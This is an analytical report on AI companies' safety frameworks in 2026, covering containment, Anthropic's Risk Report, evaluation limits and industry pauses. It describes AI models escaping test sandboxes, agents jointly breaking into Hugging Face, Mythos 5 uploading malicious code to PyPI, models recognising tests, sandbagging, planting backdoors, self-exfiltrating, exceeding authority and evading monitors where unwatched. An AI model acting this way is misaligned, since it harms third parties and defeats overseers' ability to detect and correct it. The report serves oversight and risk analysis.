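OpenAI paused some of its training and added the layers of containment and monitoring that it now uses in its research stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The company had first stopped its models from running any task in research clusters that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed tasks individually before letting them resume. OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain a very capable model.

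OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning are more detailed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for completing tasks in unintended ways and should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits at which this recognition would block further progress. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

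Anthropic built a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and set new rules for outside testers, who must run tests in hardened environments without internet access, monitor them continuously, and check whether each task is possible. The last rule addresses a cause of such behavior, because a model that can't complete its task by permitted means may be more likely to try others.

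These changes are substantial, and most of them appeared within about two months. The companies changed their engineering and announced the changes in blog posts, but they did not change their published lists of risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy predates the disclosures, and OpenAI had not yet published its rewritten Preparedness Framework at the start of December.

The delay matters because California's law requires a developer to follow its published framework. It is less clear that the state could hold a company to a practice described only in a blog post. A company might reasonably want to see which measures work before making them binding, but it could add the risk to its framework now and settle the details of the safeguards later.

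### Extreme harms or present ones

The incidents also bear on an older dispute over whether frameworks should cover only extreme harms. Most companies think they should. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, used criteria much like the Frontier Model Forum's and included a risk only if it was plausible, catastrophic, irreparable and new. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's August report, notes that the company leaves out misleading answers and mass job losses to focus on three catastrophic threat models.

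Anthropic doesn't want to expand its policy to meet every obligation it faces, partly to keep attention on catastrophic risks. It handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on society. A safety team that has to report on spam, bias and epidemics in one document may give less time to epidemics. Capability thresholds also suit some harms much better than others. Developers can sensibly decide in advance to halt if a model could help a novice make a virus. It is hard to name a test score at which a model would start to cause unemployment, because that depends on how quickly employers adopt it and what other work people can find.

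The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report gives more weight to harms that are already happening. It finds that three of its five risk areas have caused considerable damage: misuse and crime, threats to the reliability of information, and risks to critical systems. It argues that catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that the conditions that would trigger them remain poorly understood. Anthropic's own cases of spyware and propaganda support the claim about present harm.

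The two sides are closer than they seem, because the World Internet Conference doesn't recommend the same treatment for every risk. It recommends a fast response to harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and long-term monitoring with early adjustments for effects that accumulate slowly. For consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down, which is roughly what the frameworks already do. A company could follow all of these recommendations and still set thresholds only for extreme risks, as long as it made some other public commitment for the rest. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a start, though the phrase "post-deployment monitoring" leaves it mostly unclear what the company would do with what it found.

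The July break-ins are a good argument for studying events that aren't themselves catastrophic, which a stricter version of the narrow view would ignore. The attack on Hugging Face was not a catastrophe, but it showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate against a real target without their developer noticing. The same kind of failure could do far more damage with a more capable model. Companies can reasonably keep the list of thresholds short, but they should search much more widely and treat incidents like this one as evidence about catastrophic risks.

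The dispute over concentration of power is different because the harm might be extreme and irreversible. If one company or government had AI that did the work of thousands of researchers, it might gain an advantage that nobody else could check. Anterola and colleagues name power concentration among the risks that automated AI research could make worse, but none of the frameworks in the table has a separate threshold for it.

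Anthropic comes closest. It says its threshold for automated research is meant for fields in which fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. For models beyond that threshold, it recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious insiders couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe, with controls that apply to everyone up to the chief executive. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

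Developers have fair reasons to leave concentration of power out of their lists of thresholds. People disagree about when an advantage becomes illegitimate, and no test of a model would settle the question. A government might welcome the same concentration of power that its rivals fear. But the omission also suits the companies. Most threat models concern a criminal, a hostile state or the AI itself, while this danger could come from the developer's own executives, who in most companies also approve the framework. A company is badly placed to assess that risk by itself, so outside reviewers would have to examine who can use its most capable internal models and who could stop those users.

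## Whether assessments can show that a threshold has been crossed

Once a company has chosen which risks to cover, it has to find out whether a model has become dangerous in one of those ways. OpenAI says that a low score on its tests can sometimes show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. Low scores get rarer as models improve, so developers increasingly have to make decisions about models that their tests can't show to be below a threshold.

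### When a company can't rule out a crossing

OpenAI's rule is to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, its first High rating for cyber, and described the rating as a precaution. In August it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it decided that Astra had. A company can confirm or dismiss a suspicion about cyber fairly quickly, because its staff can run an attack program and see whether it works. Nobody can safely test a recipe for a biological weapon that way, so the suspicion behind a precautionary rating in biology may never be confirmed or dismissed.

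The case for the rule is a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*. If they cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion in damage, any chance above 1% is enough. Waiting for proof makes sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm they would prevent.

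But the rule has drawbacks, some of them for users. Anthropic released its most capable model in June 2026 in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. A biologist with harmless questions therefore gets a worse tool. The rule also makes ratings less informative. A High rating could mean that the company has found the dangerous ability or that it has run out of tests, and once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out whether the model has the ability.

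A company can also take precautions without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but found that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true because that threshold requires a model to substitute for a scarce specialist, and a model can help an expert team a good deal without doing that. Anthropic restricted the model anyway. The evidence seems to have mattered more to the release decision than the verdict on the threshold, which is reassuring about this release but makes the threshold's purpose less clear.

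### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than its competitors do. In its 186-page Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic assesses the risks from misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report covers events up to 15 July, including an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company doesn't plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

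The misalignment part has the most formal argument. Its threat model is an AI system that uses its extensive access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding back doors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

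To estimate the risk from these pathways, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it would show up across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

*risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents*

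The table gives Anthropic's rating for each factor.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with chance | Low |

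Anthropic makes two further claims about risks the table does not cover. It claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, so little risk lies outside the eight pathways. It also claims that nobody is likely to engineer misalignment on purpose, because getting past the company's monitoring would be difficult and few people would have a motive. Based on its claims, Anthropic would have rated the risk from the eight pathways as "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

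Most of this depends on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could plan and carry out misaligned actions without leaving signs that Anthropic's checks would pick up. Anthropic's evidence is that its models perform poorly when testers ask them to reason without writing the reasoning down, or to disguise what they are doing. The absence of worrying signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong if Claim 1 is true, but otherwise it means very little. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail if Claim 1 were false.

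An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 20% chance that nobody would stop the harm, for a combined risk of 0.2%. If Claim 1 is false, the two figures might be 10% and 90%, for a combined risk of 9%. Someone who is 90% sure of Claim 1 would then put the risk at about 1.1%, more than five times 0.2%. Over four-fifths of that risk comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, so more evidence about the other claims would hardly change the estimate.

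The basis for Claim 1 has also changed. In its February report, Anthropic started from prior expectations, drawn from sources such as its experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. It still uses that experience but now relies more on being able to see what its models are doing. This is an improvement, because testers can measure how well a model hides things. It also makes the case vulnerable to anything that weakens the link between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points to a section where Anthropic discloses that it exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. A model that gets better grades for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write such reasoning whatever it then does.

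Anthropic argues that it would stop harm from a misaligned model in time, because the model would probably have to try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then respond. Even if monitors catch only a fifth of attempts, a model that tries 20 times has about a 1% chance of avoiding them every time. However, this calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. A model that acts only where it isn't monitored, or whose monitors are switched off, could try 20 times and never be caught.

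The hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July are a problem for this argument. As thezvi notes, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and Anthropic didn't notice until it reviewed its records. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The runs took place in an outside company's test environment, while Anthropic's argument is mainly about models that its own staff use. But the incidents still show that a model can repeatedly do something serious in a place that the company believed was safe and wasn't watching closely.

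Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It says it may be wrong about covert capabilities, and that a model quietly underperforming on safety research would be hard to detect. It also says the Hugging Face break-in made it less confident that severe misalignment would be obvious. When it published the assessment, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The assessment covers only present models and makes no forecast about the next one.

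### Filters that weren't running

The chemical and biological part of the report contains a plainer failure. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, automatic filters that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed this when it wrote its February report, so it has now raised that report's rating for known weapons to "low".

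Contractors are a smaller group than the public and presumably easier to identify, so the gap may have added little danger. It matters more as evidence that capability tests can't catch every error in a risk assessment. Nothing in the episode suggests that Anthropic misjudged what its models could do. Its estimate of residual risk was wrong because it depended on a safeguard that was off for some users, and someone would have had to check whether the filter was running to find that out.

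### Measuring automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers models that could replace its researchers or double the pace of progress. Anthropic rates the risk "low", but a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models have become too capable for the best tests made up of set tasks.

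The remaining measures give conflicting results. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi. The jump to Model 2 is large, but the test also puts Mythos 5 below the earlier preview. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi reckons is about a month of normal progress. He guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and neglected its general skills. If so, the index understates the ability that the threshold is about. A company could support either a calm or a cautious verdict by choosing which measure to emphasise, without misreporting any result.

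The pace of progress is also hard to judge. Anthropic found that capabilities are growing at an increasing rate, but that the pace hasn't doubled by its definition. To measure a doubling, Anthropic has to know how fast research would have gone without AI, and no part of the company still works without it.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed two earlier Anthropic assessments. One was a pilot, published in October 2025, that mostly concerned Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic released METR's independent review of the pilot alongside one by its own staff.

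METR was more critical of the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. After also reading non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Even with access to confidential evidence, then, a well-informed reader couldn't reach Anthropic's conclusion from that evidence. The conclusion could still be right, so METR's finding doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

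The August report had no outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one but had not. This is a step back, especially since the August argument is longer and relies more on material that outsiders can't see. In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it removes text from the public version if the text could help someone misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets. An internal "Stress-Testing Team" and some outside reviewers may read the full text. That arrangement is sensible, but it protects the public only when outside reviewers are involved.

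Independent critics have focused on whether alignment assessments, which look for bad tendencies in a model, can be trusted. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, notes that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in the reliability of its assessment of Mythos Preview. Developers usually support such confidence by measuring whether the model can deceive its testers and by running auditing games, in which researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and see whether auditors can find it. Redwood argues that neither method currently gives strong support. A planted flaw may well be cruder than one that emerges on its own, and Anthropic says that the models it deliberately misaligned didn't behave subtly.

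Redwood also points out that METR's first Frontier Risk Report relies on similar claims. An outside reviewer who uses the developer's methods can catch a bad inference, but probably not a flaw in the methods.

thezvi accepts most of Anthropic's claims for current models and disputes two. He rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because a company that has missed a problem that widespread is in a poor position to stop it. He also thinks that dealing with eight listed pathways says little about the ones nobody listed. Both objections seem right. The first matters less than it may appear, since Anthropic relies there mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely in the first place.

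### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

A developer that assesses only its own models can't show how they compare with anyone else's. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and sorted them into the green, yellow and red zones of its own framework. It finished testing in July 2025, and the table summarises the results from its 2025 report.

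| Domain | What the tests involve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Breaking into servers to find a hidden string; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols; answering or refusing questions about hazards | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most yellow |
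| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the set goal while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying a working version of itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

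The laboratory didn't assign collusion a zone because the risk depends on how agents interact and couldn't be inferred from a model's ability alone. The July 2026 break-ins suggest the decision was sensible.

Some of the green ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Three of the 18 models have only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so "most models" doesn't mean most of the best ones. The yellow ratings for self-replication and deception went to reasoning models, the type developers were improving fastest. Despite its label, the test for uncontrolled AI research checks for hidden goals, not research skill. A model could pass it and still be able to replace Anthropic's researchers, so a green result doesn't show whether the model has crossed Anthropic's research threshold.

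The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026 with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues revisited five domains but left out biology and chemistry, where the earlier conclusions had been least certain. They extended the test of autonomous attacks to 32 simulated environments and added a self-replication scenario in which the agent is repeatedly threatened with termination. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation. In another experiment, misaligned examples making up 1–5% of the training data were enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects.

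They also tested remedies. One training method cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%, without damaging the models' general abilities. Written safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against learning bad behavior from their own stored memories and tools. The summary table in this version has no column for zones, so readers can't easily see whether any model moved from green to yellow or from yellow to red, which would have been the most useful result for a developer deciding about a release.

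### Tests that models outgrow

The February update used Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, and found a clear limit to what models could do. They solved easy and moderate tasks quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered from an error. By July, Anterola and colleagues noted, the best systems had almost mastered the exercises. A developer that had relied on the February limit would soon have needed a new test.

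A test is saturated when the best models score near the top. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that has just reached a dangerous level from one far beyond it. Developers also lose their cheapest way of showing that a model is safe, and are left with red-teaming, human trials and judgement. They could write harder questions, but in biology the hardest questions are also the most hazardous to write down, and good ones take experts months.

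Scores can also rise because test questions and answers have leaked into a model's training data. Anthropic recommended varied new test data for this reason in a paper of 13 November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic also warned of reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut to a passing score without doing what the test is meant to measure.

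### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, so its good behaviour in an alignment assessment is weak evidence of alignment. thezvi argues that this evidence is weakest for dangerously misaligned models, which have the most reason to behave well while people are watching. Anthropic believes its process holds up reasonably well against this problem, and its August argument partly depends on that belief.

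The Mythos 5 incident shows a different form of the problem. During a security test, the model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

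The model's written belief that nothing was real does not fully explain its attack. If that belief were the only cause, better information should have stopped the model. Anthropic thinks the model's actions were consistent with knowing the truth. Training in simulated environments may have taught the model that attacks are acceptable there, and it may then have persuaded itself that it was in one. Whatever the cause, a tester who believed the written reasoning would have reached the wrong conclusion, which is a problem for safety arguments that rely on reading it.

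### Weak attempts to bring out an ability

A test shows only what the testers manage to get the model to do, and attackers may try for longer. Anthropic's November paper criticises tests that ask a single question and count refusals. Kumari describes one of its examples, in which a user plans a romance scam step by step while claiming to be looking for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, adapt to each answer, and fail the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

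CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that some behaviour appears only over time, when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools. For example, research by Anthropic suggests that a model's behaviour can become more harmful after repeated prompts that push it towards self-reflection. Short tests will miss such behaviour however many questions they contain.

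Assessments can also easily miss rare behaviour if they include too few attempts. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A developer that had tried the same task 1,000 times before release would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing at least one. Behaviour this rare could still occur regularly once millions of people use a model.

Companies use other models as judges to read so many transcripts, and these judges also make mistakes. They may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even when it also contains the harmful information. On a benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August for judging AI safety research proposals, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging proposals is harder than spotting a dangerous answer, but the result suggests that people should still check a sample of the verdicts.

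### From a test score to a working virus

Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge would not show whether someone could use that knowledge. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices worked in a real biology laboratory. Some had access to language models and the rest had only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

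This result is compatible with the Scale AI trial, in which models greatly improved novices' answers to biosecurity questions, if a lack of knowledge isn't what holds novices back. Someone who has read a perfect explanation of how to keep cells alive can still contaminate them. The difference between the two results supports the developers' practice of looking for bottlenecks, and is a reason not to treat scores on written tests as measures of uplift.

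The trial was too small to rule out that models help, though. With groups of about equal size, the percentages amount to roughly four people against five, so a different result for one person could have reversed the order. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low rate. The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times, but the interval around that estimate included no benefit.

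The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about Mythos 5 or Astra. A new laboratory trial takes months to plan and run, by which time developers have released better models. The most realistic evidence is therefore always about outdated models, and assessments of current ones rely mostly on the least realistic tests. The trial measured almost exactly what OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes, which is meaningful help to a novice, but the result neither confirms nor refutes a High rating.

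Cases of real misuse avoid the artificial setting. Anthropic (2026) reviews such cases and tries to judge how much uplift attackers got in speed, scale and depth. The cases involve real victims and motivated attackers but have no comparison group, so an investigator has to guess how far the attackers would have got on their own. The investigator also sees only the attackers that the company caught.

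### What each view makes of the evidence

Developers can say that they designed their approach for this situation. They never claimed that tests prove a crossing, and acting when they can't rule one out has led to reasonable decisions so far. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before it was sure, and Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, although it hasn't tied that choice to a threshold. Even thezvi, who criticises much of Anthropic's reasoning, thinks both companies have mostly made good decisions about what to release. The approach will become harder to sustain as tests saturate. If developers can't rule out a crossing for any new model, they will have to apply strong safeguards to all of them, and thresholds will no longer distinguish one model from another.

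Risk-management specialists would object that Anthropic's ratings are words. Nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low", or say whether two "low" risks add up to something higher. Anthropic's formula is a risk model without numbers, and rough ranges for each factor would at least show readers how much depends on Claim 1. The laboratory trial shows how wide those ranges would be, which is a reason to publish them. Readers can't tell from "low" whether the company thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a million, and people who agree on the word may disagree about the probability.

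For supporters of shared risk management, the evidence mainly supports an argument about cost. Saturation affects every developer, and a trial with 600 novices would be expensive for one company but cheap for each if a dozen split the cost. The results would be useful to all of them, as long as the trial included models from several developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory has shown that one group can run the same tests on competing models. Such tests would be more useful if they covered the same abilities as the companies' own thresholds.

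The strongest evidence for outside verification comes from the failures that involved little difficult science. Filters weren't running on contractors' chats for eleven months, and for about three months nobody noticed that models had broken into real organisations' systems. An auditor could have looked for both problems by checking settings and logs. But nobody yet has a reliable way to find out whether Mythos 5 has covert capabilities, or how much it would help a novice in a laboratory, so an auditor couldn't have answered those questions either.

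## Whether companies keep their commitments and cooperate while competing

An assessment protects people only if the company acts on it, and a company loses the most by acting when a competitor is about to release a similar model. Since 2025, the leading companies have made their written promises depend more on what their competitors do. Yet in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped work they could have continued.

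### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original promise did not depend on what other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptably low.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise on 24 February with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second to the whole industry but won't commit to following it alone. Some of these recommendations were firm commitments in the old policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

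The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that nobody, not even a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, log all its critical development work, and publish the results with an outside review. A company could do all of this and still have a model that a foreign government could steal.

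Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

This reasoning, like the case for common minimum standards, is stronger for misuse than for accidents, because a developer that pauses removes its own share of the accident risk whatever the others do.

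Critics also object that Anthropic speeds up the race it cites as its justification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's example raises everyone's standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that this is a bad trade if Anthropic's own standards are too low.

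Anthropic did make some promises that depend on its competitors. The last row of the table is a situation for which it made none.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can |
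| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific promise |

The promises to delay apply only to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and the company said in August that none had. Even if one does, the last situation may well be the most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but the company would make that decision at the time.

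A company that writes its own policy can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's history that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger security standard, it decided that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had a reason each time (hurried tests are worse, and few employees could steal a model), but someone who looked only for broken promises would miss both changes.

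Anthropic has done well on some softer goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company was almost three months early in building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

### When a competitor's weak safeguards justify weaker ones

OpenAI kept its requirements, but its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to lower the safeguards for a dangerous ability if another developer releases a model that has the ability but lacks comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

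The clause exists because, if anyone can already get a virus-making recipe from a competitor's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model would inconvenience honest biologists and hardly slow an attacker.

As with Microsoft's moving baseline for biology, the difficulty is that small increases add up. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted disaster is 1% a year, and companies treat any increase of less than a tenth as not meaningful. A change that raises the chance to 1.09% is acceptable, and so is a later one that raises it by the same proportion again. After eight such changes the chance is about 2%. It has doubled, though no company approved more than a small increase. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't said how large a meaningful increase would be.)

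A fixed starting point would prevent this. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer helps less, since that developer may have almost none. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far.

Anthropic's policy has a marginal-risk clause too, with more procedural requirements. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must publish a report on what it knows about those competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the industry's total. Readers would at least learn that the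 total had grown, but the policy doesn't set a limit on that total.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The companies' conduct in 2026 was better than these clauses would suggest.

| Month | Company | What it held back | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cyber |
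| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training that reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority |
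| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, from November to January | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters covered the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Only OpenAI's restraint in August is clearly linked to a framework, since the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. Even there, the break-in was at least as important. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. That fault is closest to loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no threshold. Anthropic's policy has no cyber category. Frameworks may still have helped indirectly, because a company that already has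 a safety team with some authority can stop work faster, but outsiders can't measure that.

The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from other influences. Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside the company's offices on the day of the listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Rumours were also circulating that the company had found ways to defeat encryption, which it hasn't confirmed. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required it either, though since April the policy has made clear that the company may pause whenever it sees fit.

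American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so a six-week delay could erase half of a company's lead. Anthropic is delaying the start of training, so any release of that model would come later still. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and it says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

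It is less clear what else Anthropic has stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models, but notes that it had kept releasing models in recent months.

Investors didn't punish the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's price is weak evidence. Restraint can also help a company politically. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own pauses while calling for stricter rules.

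These cases show that the two companies will accept delays of several weeks, usually after something has gone wrong. They give little reason to expect either company to wait a year while a competitor overtakes it, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote its policy to avoid.

### Four attempts to cooperate

Each company would give up less in a joint pause than by pausing alone. By December 2026 the companies had one established industry body and three newer efforts.

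| | Who takes part | What they share or promise | What happens to a defector | Delivered by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Guidance, and private warnings about threats and flaws | No published penalty | Reports; outsiders can't assess the warnings |
| Planned standards authority | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Common standards and approved auditors | Undecided | No public launch |
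| Amodei's pacing plan | Anthropic, with OpenAI matching one step | Inside access for evaluators | Evaluators may publish criticism | A METR team inside Anthropic |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No legal penalty | Dates for the first steps |

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to tell one another about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in frontier models. Outsiders can't tell how much they share. The Forum publishes its general guidance, but the most recent item listed in its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* dates from June 2025, more than a year before the break-ins.

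The events of July 2026 make a good case for sharing incidents quickly. Anthropic reviewed its own tests, and found break-ins, only after OpenAI disclosed its failure. That disclosure was public, though, so any developer could read it. Private warnings are more useful for flaws that attackers could copy.

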